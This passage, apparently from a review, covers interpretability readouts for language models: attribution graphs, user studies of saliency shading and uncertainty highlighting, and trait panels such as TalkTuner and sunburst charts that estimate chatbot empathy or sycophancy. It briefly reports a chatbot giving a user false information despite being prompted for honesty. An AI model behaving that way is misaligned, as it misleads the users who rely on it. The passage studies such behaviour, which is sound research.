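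Tufanov and colleagues say this approach runs about 100 times faster than typical methods that replace activations one at a time, and they tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B would take roughly 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Tufanov and colleagues' graph is harder to interpret because it shows neurons instead of features. Users can see which parts of the model were involved, but they have to work out what those parts represent. Tufanov and colleagues report no study of people using the tool.

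### How much a graph covers, and how long it takes to read

The completeness score counts a node as largely explained if most of its direct inputs are features. The replacement score is stricter, measuring the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues' example graph is for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". It scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 when each layer has a separate transcoder.

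These scores describe the copy. To compare it with the original, the researchers switched off features one at a time across 20 prompts. The influence between pairs of features in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. In a broader test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting shifts in the activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The difference then grew from layer to layer, so a short path in a graph is more trustworthy than a long one.

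Neither test covers what the method leaves out. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. When Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced that letter to a feature active on the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Hanna and colleagues mention later work that adds features for attention. Graphs also include only active features by default, so a reader looking for the cause of a false answer may not see that the model's usual "can't answer" features were switched off.

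Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as successes that still capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate dates from March 2025 and is the team's judgement of its own work, so another group might get a different figure.

Anthropic estimated that reading a graph takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that the interface takes time to learn. Each graph also explains only one token. At three hours per graph, a 300-token reply would take 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. A graph is therefore practical for investigating a single puzzling word, but a quicker readout would usually be needed to find that word first.

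### Following a word without a verdict

Attribution graphs are meant to produce an explanation. Benabdallah (2026) argues in *Interpretative Interfaces* that this is the wrong goal for most readers. Her proposal, written for a workshop at the human–computer interaction conference CHI 2026, concerns scientists who use language models to find and read papers. She writes that an explanation tends to end an inquiry and gives the system authority over its user, and that people come to understand a complicated thing by handling it.

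She draws an analogy with the history of the book. Early manuscripts were heavy, had no spaces between words and served a few trained readers. Better scripts and smaller formats made books easier to use, but she gives equal weight to margins and the gaps between lines, where readers could comment, translate and disagree. She suggests the middle layers of a language model could serve a similar purpose.

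In the proposed interface, a reader selects a token and follows its activation through the layers. Software reduces each activation to a point on a flat map, so the token traces a path as the model processes its context. The reader can compare several paths and attach notes to a token at a particular layer. Over time the notes form a "glossed model", named after the commentary in medieval manuscripts. Benabdallah is also designing a "swatchbook" of different ways to draw the layers, including strata, constellations and overlays, because she thinks no single picture is correct. The interface does not explain what the model was doing or indicate whether to trust it.

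The flat map is a weak point because it keeps only two of the 768 numbers in each activation of GPT-2 small, the model behind her prototype. If an activation had only three numbers and moved from $(2, 1, 0)$ to $(2, 1, 6)$, a map of the first two would show no movement. Methods such as principal component analysis reduce this problem by choosing the directions in which the data vary most, but large variation need not reflect meaning. Ameisen and colleagues note that activations in GPT-2 grow exponentially in length from layer to layer. Unless the software corrects for this, a word may seem to move far in the later layers simply because its vector got longer. A reader who annotated that movement as a change of meaning would be mistaken, and without a verdict or a test in the interface, they would have no way to find out.

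Benabdallah supports the idea with literary theory and the history of reading. The design work followed a two-month ethnographic study of how scientists read with AI. In March 2026 the project was still exploratory, with workshops for scientists, educators and artists planned but not held. She reports no results from users, so there is no direct evidence yet that following a token through the layers helps anyone understand a model.

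## Do readers take from the marks what the numbers say?

The number behind a mark in an overlay may be inaccurate, as when a gradient score is low for a word that decided the model's output. Readers may also misinterpret a mark whose number is accurate. Researchers can study this misinterpretation without a working readout. They shade words at random, tell people what the shading stands for, and check whether anything besides the shade affects how people interpret the shading.

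### Shading words at random

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* with 50 crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw 150 short sentences from English reviews, with words highlighted in red of varying strength. The researchers told the workers that redder words had more influence on a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative, but the strengths were random and differed from worker to worker. They asked about one word in each sentence: "How important (1-7) do you think the word 'X' was to the model?"

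No rating is the correct one for a given shade of red, so the researchers couldn't count errors in the 7,500 answers. They looked instead at what the ratings depended on, using an ordinal generalised additive mixed model. This places each rating on a hidden continuous scale, $y^{*}$, and builds the hidden score from separate curves:

$$y^{*} = f_1(\text{shade}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + u_{\text{worker}} + v_{\text{sentence}}$$

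Each curve $f$ takes whatever smooth shape fits the ratings. The terms $u$ and $v$ allow for workers who rate generously and for unusual sentences, and a set of cut points divides the hidden scale into the seven possible ratings. The full version also includes interactions between pairs of factors. Because the shades were random, long words were no redder than short ones on average, so any effect of length on the ratings must come from the reader.

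Shade had by far the largest effect on the workers' ratings. Its curve spans roughly ten units of the hidden scale, and each of the other curves spans about one or less, so the workers mostly read the colour as intended. But five other factors changed their ratings. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. They also rose as the session went on, perhaps because workers at first saved the highest ratings for later. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, and strongly positive or negative words got higher ones. A word of the same shade got a lower rating when other words in its sentence were redder.

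Suppose "van" and "delivery" both score 0.5 in the sentence "The van made the delivery". The study used a fixed-width font, so the same red covers about 2.7 times as much of the screen behind "delivery" as behind "van". To use invented numbers, say the shade adds 5.0 to each word's hidden score, and length adds 0.1 for "van" and 0.5 for "delivery". The totals are then 5.1 and 5.5. If the cut point between ratings of 4 and 5 is 5.3, the reader gives "van" a 4 and "delivery" a 5.

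Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers, German sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. They then ran it in English with 60 new workers, using real integrated-gradients scores instead of random ones. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, a follow-up by Jacovi and colleagues (2023), repeated the task with sentences from Wikipedia. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on ratings. A dash means the analysis did not include that factor.

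| Factor | English reviews, random shades | German, random shades | English reviews, integrated gradients | English Wikipedia, random shades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Place in the session | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rank of the shade in its sentence | yes | no | yes | no |
| Positive or negative meaning | yes | – | no | – |
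| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no |

Only word length affected the ratings in every study. A finding of no effect is weaker evidence than a finding of an effect, because the German study collected half as many ratings as the first English one, and the integrated-gradients study collected only about 3,000 with ordinary shading. Some of the German results seem to reflect the readers' own ideas about checking facts. For example, among the grammatical roles, numbers and expressions of time such as "today" got the highest ratings.

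### Neighbouring words and fixed phrases

Jacovi and colleagues tested whether the marks on either side of a word change how people read that word's mark. They asked the same question as before about 150 Wikipedia sentences and told people that the model was deciding whether each sentence stated a fact. Sixty-four people saw random shades, and another 36 saw scores from SHAP, an attribution method that compares each word's effect with an average case.

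The researchers added the difference in shade between a word and each of its neighbours to their statistical model. They counted two words as a fixed phrase if the words formed a small grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often, as in "such as". With random shades, a moderately shaded word seemed more important when the word to its left was darker and the two formed a fixed phrase. A darker word to its right in the same phrase had no detectable effect. A darker neighbour on either side made the word seem less important if the two didn't form a fixed phrase.

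For example, "York" could have a score of 0.5, and the same shade, in both "New York" and "visited York", with the word before it at 0.9 each time. Readers would still tend to rate "York" as more important in "New York", where they attribute some of the importance of "New" to it, than in "visited York", where it looks pale next to "visited".

With SHAP scores, neighbours still affected the ratings, but in a different pattern. This time, the right-hand neighbour in a fixed phrase pulled the ratings of pale words towards its own shade and pushed those of medium words away from it. The researchers suspect this is because SHAP scores for nearby words depend on one another. Because the pattern varies with the type of score, a designer can't fix the problem with one rule for all readouts. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as proof that such effects exist in one plausible setting, and they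 question whether single words are the right unit to mark. Shading a whole phrase in one tone would avoid misleading contrasts inside it, but the software would need rules for where each phrase ends and how to combine its scores.

### Corrected shading, bars and outlines

Schuff and colleagues tested two remedies, corrected shading and bars, in their study with 60 workers. Each worker saw 50 sentences with each remedy and 50 with ordinary shading.

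The corrected shading used the statistical model from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate. Software then lightened or darkened those words in small steps. For "Great people!" this removed 94.9% of the predicted distortion, but the prediction came from the same model that guided the correction. With real readers, the correction removed the drift in ratings over the session. It didn't remove the effect of word length, which changed shape but distorted ratings just as much. Pale words also got higher ratings than before. By design, the correction gives different shades to words with equal scores, so a reader who compares the shades with a legend will get the numbers wrong.

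The bar charts gave every word the same drawing area, separate from the text, and a fixed scale from 0 to 1. They eliminated the effect of word length, which supports the idea that readers had been responding to the amount of colour. Schuff and colleagues also expected the fixed scale to stop people judging each score against the rest of the sentence, but people still did. The bars didn't remove the drift over the session either, and most of the other distortions remained under both remedies. The researchers think distortions due to personal beliefs would require a correction fitted to each reader.

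Bars also need room beside the text, which is easier to find for one sentence than for a page. How well a drawing works may also depend on the text. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), people rated how helpful they found highlights of a model's attention in medical documents. The ratings depended on the combination of drawing style and article type, and peaked at around 3 out of 5. People rated the model's predicted probability, a single number, above 4 on average. These ratings measure usefulness, so a low rating doesn't show that people misunderstood the highlights.

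Outlines are another alternative to shading. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for SAE features in a model that processes images. The reader studied bird photographs that strongly activate a feature, with the active regions marked, and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The reader chose correctly 70.6% of the time with a colour overlay and 67.0% with outlines, where guessing would give 50%. When the examples also included reconstructions with the feature turned up and down, the figures were 72.1% with the overlay and 70.5% with outlines.

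That reader was GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model, so the result gives no evidence about how people see colour and outlines, whether in images or in text. The difference is also modest. The comparison covered 200 features, and in another test of the same size on the same bird collection, high-activation images alone gave an accuracy of 63.4%, so the choice of features can apparently matter more than the drawing. The task would still work well with people and text. Researchers could show people marked snippets and ask which of two new sentences activates the feature more, which has a right answer, unlike a rating of importance.

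### A word that mattered and a good reason

One of Schuff and colleagues' workers rated the importance of a shaded full stop as 3, saying they couldn't see why it would be important "even though the AI coded it as red color". The researchers describe such answers as a substitution, in which people find it hard to judge what mattered to the model and instead judge what would matter to them. The higher ratings for emotional words fit this explanation, though the effect appeared in only one of the two studies that tested for it.

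A study of fake product reviews found stronger signs of the same confusion. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) asked 166 people to compare two explanations of a classifier's verdicts. One shaded words using layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method. The other was a list of reasons written by a language model, based on cues that ten people had described in interviews about how they spot fakes. On a scale from −2 (shading much better) to 2 (list much better), the list averaged 1.31 for how understandable it was and 0.83 for how little effort it took.

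Many participants thought an explanation described both the classifier and the review. One said an explanation "shows whether the review is good". Participants often found the shading arbitrary because it marked words without giving a reason. Another participant asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant".

In one example, a supposed buyer describes the same product as a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son. The list points out the contradiction, which no single shaded word could show. But Naveed and colleagues didn't test whether the classifier had picked up the contradiction. Participants may have preferred a good argument for the verdict to an accurate account of how the classifier reached it. The researchers warn that persuasive explanations can be unfaithful to the model. The comparison also put shading at a disadvantage. In the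 printed example, the shaded review has no capitals or punctuation, while the list quotes a punctuation mistake as evidence.

Readers who confuse how much a word mattered to the model with how much it should have mattered may dismiss an accurate mark on a word that looks irrelevant, or take a mark on a sensible word as a sign that the model reasons well. The marks they dismiss may be the ones they most need to see. For example, a reader who thinks punctuation can't matter would dismiss a mark on the double colons that Dugan and colleagues' detector treated as a sign of GPT-4o. To measure this confusion directly, researchers could ask readers both how much each word mattered to the model and how much it should have mattered. Schuff and colleagues asked only the first question.

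### Marks for uncertain words

The studies described so far concern classifiers that read a text. When a language model writes the text, designers often shade words according to how uncertain the model was about them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this shading with 192 people in the United States, nearly all with a university degree and none working in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

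One group of 48 saw plain answers. Another group of 48 saw a red background that darkened with each word's uncertainty. For a word made of $n$ tokens, to which the model gave probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the formula is

$$\text{uncertainty} = 1 - \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_j\Big)$$

If a word has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, its uncertainty is about 0.26. This number measures how unlikely the model rated the tokens it wrote. A word can be marked red because the model split its probability between "large" and "big", even though the choice doesn't affect any fact, while a false statement made of high-probability tokens gets almost no colour. People checking a medical answer want to know whether it is true, so they can easily mistake the colour for a measure of accuracy.

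Readers who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for readers who saw plain answers. Their accuracy was about the same, at 64.8% and 65.7%. Agreement was higher for both the AI's right answers and its wrong ones. Some people treated the red as a warning, and one wanted to double-check answers with many red words. Others called the marks "visual noise". Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassured people. One possible reason is that readers take an unmarked word as confirmed, but the study didn't ask what they thought an unmarked word meant.

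One more group saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer, and another saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step. Neither display raised agreement. But the researchers computed these scores differently, by asking the model to state its own uncertainty, so the comparison can't show whether marking individual words caused the difference.

Changing the number behind the mark can help more than changing the colour. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested highlights in computer code with 30 programmers. One version highlighted the tokens to which the code model had given the lowest probability. Another used a separate model to predict which tokens a programmer would edit. Programmers worked faster and made more targeted changes with the highlights based on predicted edits. They are likely to read any highlight as "check this",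 and only the second version was built to mark what needs checking. Participants also asked for the reasons behind the highlights and for control over the threshold.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) organises uncertain passages into a ranked list to inspect, each with context and suggested responses. In a study with 18 people, this made checking more efficient and reduced reported workload compared with plain confidence cues. The system differed from the plain cues in several ways, so the study can't show which of them helped, but its added context resembles the notes that Naveed and colleagues' participants wanted.

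### From heat maps to feature overlays

The effect of word length should carry over to SAE feature overlays, because it comes from the amount of colour on the screen, whatever the colour stands for. The effect appeared with random shades, integrated gradients and SHAP scores. It could matter more in feature and trait overlays than in a classifier's heat map, because important activations often fall on punctuation. In the invented sentence about a poem, the sycophancy score peaked on the full stop, where even the darkest shade covers only one character.

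People will probably also judge the shades in a feature overlay against one another. The effect of neighbouring words may differ, though, because a single feature usually leaves most of a text blank, while most words in the heat-map studies had some colour. Some of the workers in Schuff and colleagues' study treated a very pale word as different in kind from one that looked uncoloured, although the scores differed only in degree. Hiding weak activations below a threshold would make that apparent difference sharper.

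It is much less clear whether people understand what a feature activation measures. The rating studies asked how important a word was to the model, which is a reasonable question about an attribution score. But if readers rated "Mum" as important to the reply because a "family members" feature was active on it, they would be mistaking the feature's presence for influence on the reply, even if they had read the shade correctly. None of these studies showed people SAE features or measured how often they make this mistake.

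None of these studies tested feature labels either. A label could help readers by telling them what the colour stands for, but it could also make them more likely to assume that the feature affected the reply. If a shaded "brilliant" is labelled "flattery", readers may take flattery as the reason the model wrote the word, even when the feature had no effect on the reply. Researchers could test this by showing the same marks with and without labels and asking readers whether the model would have written something different with the feature switched off. They could then check the answers by switching the feature off in the model.

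## Do readouts help people judge a model?

Reading a display correctly is only useful if it helps people do something else, such as notice a mistaken assumption, predict what a chatbot will do, or decide whether to use its answer. The experiments that come closest to testing this used summary panels built for ordinary users. Participants mostly liked the panels, but it is harder to tell whether they judged the chatbots better, because that depends on what the researchers counted as a correct judgement.

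### Seeing what the chatbot assumes

Chen and colleagues asked 19 people to try TalkTuner, the panel that shows a chatbot's guesses about its user. All 19 had a degree, nine had a doctorate, and 16 were students or researchers. Each person asked for advice on a trip, an exercise plan and an outfit for a friend's birthday party. They did one task in an ordinary chat window, one with the panel, and one with the panel and controls for changing the guesses. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

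The researchers compared the readings with what people reported about their own age, gender and education. After six turns, the readings were right 78% of the time on average. This group was a poor test of accuracy, though, because all 19 people fell into one education category (college degree) and at least 17 fell into one age category (18 to 64). Guessing "adult, college-educated, female" every time would have been right for all 19 on education, at least 17 on age and 11 on gender, an average of 82 to 86%. The comparison is a little unfair to TalkTuner, since this guess was chosen with knowledge of who took part, but only gender varied enough in this group to test the readings much.

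Accuracy was also higher for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), averaged over whole conversations, including the early turns when the chatbot had little information. With eight men and 11 women, a few unusual conversations could account for much of the gap. Some of the women found the errors frustrating, and one felt "a little offended" at not being understood.

A reading that is wrong about the user can still match how the chatbot is treating them. For example, the panel showed one man as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to him. The researchers saw several cases like this. For judging the model, this match matters more than whether the reading is correct about the user, and the 78% figure doesn't measure the match.

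The controls helped nearly half of the participants find answers they considered biased or stereotyped. One person asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status towards "low", and got an eight-day trip. Another found that changing the education or socioeconomic setting made the answer much shorter. Three people got more detailed answers with gender set to male. Another participant, a woman who also got better answers that way, said she was sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match her own profile.

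In an ordinary chat window, users can't see such differences because each sees only their own answer. Chen and colleagues had not anticipated the shortened holiday, which is a good argument for giving people the controls. But each discovery is based on only a few answers, and the controls change the activations more strongly than an ordinary conversation would. Researchers would need to repeat the request many times, with different destinations, to learn whether the chatbot regularly offers poorer users less. Participants also didn't want to remove every stereotype; the man who got the dresses would have welcomed a conventional answer for men.

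Five people said the chatbot's guesses about them made them uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. Correcting a guess can also be unpleasant, since a poor user might have to set their own status to "low". Participants still strongly wanted to see the readings (6.11 out of 7 on average). One said that if the chatbot was always going to make such guesses, she would rather see and adjust them.

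Participants' trust in the chatbot rose in some cases and fell in others. Ten participants connected their trust with whether it had guessed correctly about them, and several trusted it less after finding stereotyped answers. It is reasonable to trust a chatbot less when its answer gets worse after the user's gender changes. Gains in trust are harder to justify, because a chatbot can guess correctly that its user is a young woman and still give her a bad exercise plan. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the panel helped people tell good advice from bad. Their study gives good evidence that the panel drew attention to things people cared about, but little evidence that people's trust became better founded.

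### Predicting a chatbot from its instructions

In a 2025 study, Karny and colleagues recruited 80 Americans through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and asked them to make predictions that the researchers could score. Each person wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show each of eight traits. Then 42 people saw the sunburst chart of trait scores for their prompt, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with the bot and could go back to revise the prompt.

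The eight traits have 16 labels, such as "sycophantic" and "honest". The researchers left out "toxic" because none of the prompts produced a toxic score. For 11 of the other 15 labels, the average prediction differed significantly from the average score. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic and much less serious. The researchers call this an optimism bias and a reason to give people such panels. The finding doesn't show that the panel helps, because everyone made their predictions before the chart appeared.

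The result may also overstate how badly people predict. Predictions correlated positively with the scores for every label. The correlation for empathy was 0.68, so people had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more of it. They were wrong about how high the scores would be, but that depends on where the panel's scale ends. A person who gives empathy 9 out of 10 probably doesn't mean 90% of the highest score that a set of invented extreme prompts could produce. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting coarse ratings to the panel's scale may have made people look less accurate than they were.

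Seeing the chart made no detectable difference to what people did. Those with the chart wrote 1.64 different prompts on average, compared with 1.58 for those without it, and their finished chatbots had similar trait scores. The two groups were also equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. The study measured only that confidence at the end, and participants didn't predict the traits a second time, so it can't show whether the chart made anyone's predictions more accurate.

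The groups did differ in trust. After the chat, people with the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, and people without it gave 5.13, with a p-value of 0.042. If the chart had no effect, a gap at least this large would therefore appear in about 4% of such studies. But the researchers compared ten survey measures in this way. With ten independent measures and no real effects, the chance that at least one would fall below the usual cutoff of 0.05 is

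$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

The ten measures overlap, so the true figure differs, but a single result just under the cutoff is still weak evidence. The chart group had also reported slightly more trust before seeing the chart, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

Karny and colleagues interpret the higher trust as a response to seeing how a prompt affects the model, and they argue that this supports informed consent even if users can't predict the chatbot any better. A sceptic could equally see the higher trust as a danger because, if the effect is real, the chart made people trust a chatbot more without making them better at designing one. People rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to use it again even though their designs didn't improve, so such ratings are a poor guide to whether a panel works.

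The researchers point out that the task may have been too easy to show a benefit, because most sensible prompts produce an acceptable supportive chatbot. A harder task might reveal more, as suggested by the experience of one participant who had explicitly asked for honesty, saw on the chart that honesty wasn't a priority, and then received false information from the bot.

### Comparing no panel, a fixed panel and an updating one

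The 2026 study was larger and asked people to rate the chatbot after using it. Karny and colleagues recruited 246 people for two sessions each, the first without a panel. For the second, they randomly assigned 81 people to have no panel again, 85 to see a fixed sunburst based only on the system prompt, and 80 to see the version that updates after every message and includes the drift panel.

Each session used a different persona. The "assistant" persona had instructions to obey the user, and the "role-play" persona to be bold, express opinions and play any character the user proposed. Half the participants started with the assistant and half with the role-play persona. In each session, participants read the system prompt, rated what they expected of the chatbot on the six traits, chatted with it for ten minutes about anything they liked, and then rated the traits again. The instructions told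 them to watch how the chatbot's personality changed.

The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1, the same as the trait scores. They then calculated each person's *calibration error*, the typical gap between the person's ratings and the scores:

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6} (r_t - s_t)^2}$$

Here $r_t$ is the person's rating for trait $t$ and $s_t$ is the reference score. Squaring the gaps makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones. The main analysis used each trait's average score over the conversation as the reference, and others used the score from the system prompt alone or from the last turn.

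In the first session, which had no panel, errors rose after people chatted with the bot, from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-play persona.

The table gives the second session's results as Cohen's $d$, the difference between group averages divided by the spread among individuals. Negative values mean that errors were smaller with a panel or, in the last column, with the updating panel.

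| Ratings compared with | Any panel against none | Updating panel against fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat: score from the system prompt | −0.49 | both groups saw the same chart |
| After the chat: score from the system prompt | −0.34 | no significant difference |
| After the chat: score at the last turn | −0.35 | no significant difference |
| After the chat: average score (main measure) | −0.36 | −0.32 |

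An effect of −0.36 is modest. If errors follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a random person with a panel would have a smaller error than a random person without one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if panels had no effect. Similarly, a random person with the updating panel would have a smaller error than one with the fixed panel about 59% of the time. Having a panel helped mainly with the role-play persona, which people had also found harder to rate in the first session.

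The result for the updating panel is the weaker of the two. It appears in only one of the three after-chat comparisons (p = 0.037). Karny and colleagues sensibly argue that people's ratings should be compared with the average score because people were rating the whole conversation. But they didn't register their hypotheses in advance, which they recommend for future studies. The paper also reports an average error of 0.33 for the two panel groups, which is hard to reconcile with first-session errors of 0.6 to 0.7 and such modest effects, so the size of the improvement on the rating scale is unclear.

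During the study, people without a panel became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, and their trust rose by 0.27 points. People with a panel showed no such increase, and the researchers conclude that the panels tempered overconfidence. That would be useful, because it might make people more careful even if they never learned to read the scores precisely. However, a significant rise in one group and none in the other doesn't show that the groups differ, and comparing the changes directly would give stronger evidence.

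People with the updating panel said they checked it more often than people with the fixed one and referred to it more when rating the chatbot. The two groups rated their panels similarly for usability, though the fixed panel seemed clearer to its users.

### Understanding the chatbot or reading the panel

Karny and colleagues infer that the panels helped people understand how the chatbot behaved. But they counted a rating as correct if it matched the trait score, which the panels display. People could get closer to that score by reading the panel, even if the score had little to do with the chatbot's replies.

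Some of the results suggest this. The largest effect came before the chat, when people with a panel could see the chart and the reference scores as they filled in the rating form. The researchers treat that comparison mainly as a check that people understood the chart. One participant with the fixed panel said they used the chart "to guide ratings". They rated the chatbot as mildly sycophantic, close to their prediction before the chat. However, the later scores, which the fixed panel didn't show, were strongly towards honesty.

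A participant identified as P224 shows why the choice of reference matters. P224 had the updating panel and asked the role-play persona for advice on making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator. P224 looked at the panel but decided to judge the replies by reading them, called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it +1 for empathy, the highest possible rating. The empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. Suppose P224's other five ratings were each off by 0.2 (an invented figure). The error would be

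$$\sqrt{\frac{(1 - (-0.38))^2 + 5 \times 0.2^2}{6}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.904 + 0.2}{6}} \approx 0.59$$

In this example, P224 looks like a poor judge almost entirely because of a disagreement with the panel about whether the chatbot was empathetic. Without that disagreement, the error would be about 0.2. The researchers treat the case as a failure to use available information, though they acknowledge that the replies read as supportive on the surface. If the replies were in fact empathetic, the study counted a correct judgement as a large error.

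A score of −0.38 may also not mean "unempathetic", because it describes the model's state before each reply and because zero on the panel's scale may not be neutral. The paper gives average empathy scores over many turns for three conversations, and all three are negative (−0.38, −0.46 and −0.51). The chatbot may have been cold in all three, two of which included practical questions about money, but the same pattern would appear if the zero point were too high.

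Karny and colleagues take the rise in error during the first session as evidence that people can't learn a model's underlying behaviour from its text. But error would also rise if the scores were a poor guide to the replies. People who read the replies carefully would then move further from the scores, and this would count as worse judgement in the study.

A panel can also reduce the error just by teaching people how its scale works. Suppose all six scores are 0.4 away from zero, some positive and some negative. Someone who gets every direction right but always picks the end of the scale has an error of 0.6, while someone who rates every trait as zero has an error of only 0.4. If most readings are moderate, seeing a few of them would lead people to give more moderate ratings, which would reduce their error without teaching them anything about this chatbot.

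The researchers reply that people couldn't have copied the answer from the screen, because the ratings concerned the whole interaction. People had to combine information from many turns, and the researchers argue that this required a mental model of the chatbot. The results give this reply some support. If people with the updating panel had copied its last reading, they should have had a clear advantage when their ratings were compared with the last turn's score, but the study found no significant advantage.

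Someone who combines many readings is still reading the panel, though. Another participant, P229, watched the percentages change after each question and compared them throughout the conversation. P229 had expected an empathetic chatbot but ended up rating its empathy at −0.4, very close to the average score of −0.46. A person could do this by following the numbers without reading any of the chatbot's replies. Combining readings therefore rules out copying one number, but it doesn't show that people learned how the chatbot behaves.

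One case supports the score itself, because a participant who couldn't see it reached a similar judgment. P146 had the fixed panel, which showed very mild empathy (+0.08) throughout. After P146 changed the subject to retirement savings, the hidden empathy score fell to −0.65 and stayed low. P146 found the model "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The researchers chose their four cases to illustrate good and bad calibration, so we can't use the cases of P146 and P224 to estimate how often readers and scores agree.

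Researchers could find out whether P224 was right about the replies by asking several people who have seen neither the panel nor the scores to rate them. Karny and colleagues have published the study's data, so if the files include the conversations, nobody would need to rerun the experiment. The ratings wouldn't fully address Karny and colleagues' argument that a model can be inclined towards sycophancy before any sentence looks sycophantic.

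The decisive test would be to have participants predict, after the chat, how the chatbot will respond to new messages, such as a confident false claim or news of a death in the family. The researchers would then send each message many times from the same point in the conversation. They would count how often the chatbot agreed with the false claim, and raters who knew nothing about the panel would judge its replies to the bad news. If people with a panel predicted these results better than people without one, they would have learned something about the model from it. If they were better only at matching the trait scores, they would have learned only how to read the panel.

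### Checking a readout by experiment

Specialists can already make some checks of this kind. *ConceptViz* describes an interface for researchers to find SAE features related to a concept. The user enters the concept, and the software shows how well it matches the SAEs at different layers of Gemma-2-2B. The user then chooses an SAE and explores its 16,384 features on a map, where nearby features have related meanings. To check a promising feature, the user can type new text to see where the feature is active, then turn it up or down to see whether the model's output changes as expected.

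If the output doesn't change as expected, the user has a reason to doubt the feature's label. Users can run a similar test with TalkTuner's controls, but the trait panels only show readings.

The interface's makers evaluated it with two worked scenarios and a user study. They report that it made features easier to find and validate, and helped researchers form more accurate mental models of them. This supports using readouts in research, where people have the time and training to test a hypothesis. The benefit also concerns individual features, and a researcher may learn exactly what a feature responds to without knowing whether the model will give safe advice.

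### When people become cautious but keep the text

Even a display that makes people more sceptical may not change what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an interface that compares a model's answers with scientific papers. The study is a useful comparison because the interface puts extra evidence beside a model's text, and the researchers measured both what people thought and what they did. However, the interface doesn't measure anything inside the model, so it isn't a readout in the sense used for the panels.

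PaperTrail breaks the answer and the papers into claims and matches them. The user can see which of the papers' claims appear in the answer and which relevant ones it omits, and a bar shows the share it includes. The comparison interface had ordinary source links, which opened the passage behind a sentence. Twenty-six NASA researchers used both interfaces to edit drafts that Gemini had written about missions to Mars. In one task they compared four papers, and in the other they defended one of the papers against likely criticisms.

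Trust in the model was lower with PaperTrail, at 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22 ($p = 0.015$). To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how much of the draft each person kept:

$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{word edits}}{\text{number of words in the longer version}}$$

The reliance score leaves out common words such as "the" and counts different forms of a word as the same. If a draft has 200 words left after common words are removed and a person replaces 50 of them, the score is $1 - 50/200 = 0.75$. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.313$). People's confidence in their finished text didn't differ significantly either.

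Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggested about 20 minutes per task, and more than half of the participants mentioned lacking time. One wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The system took about 90 seconds on average to answer a new question, and some people found the screen cluttered. These conditions make it hard to act on a doubt, but they aren't unusual. People often use a language model because they have little time, and those reading a panel beside a chat would have the same problem.

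Some of the fall in trust may have come from frustration with the interface rather than from the evidence on the screen. Participants rated PaperTrail as less usable than the ordinary links, and people who found either interface less usable also tended to trust the model less. The instructions asked them to rate only the model, but their view of the interface could still have affected their ratings. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, for rushing, entering gibberish or being unable to engage because of delays, so the results partly leave out the people who coped worst with the system.

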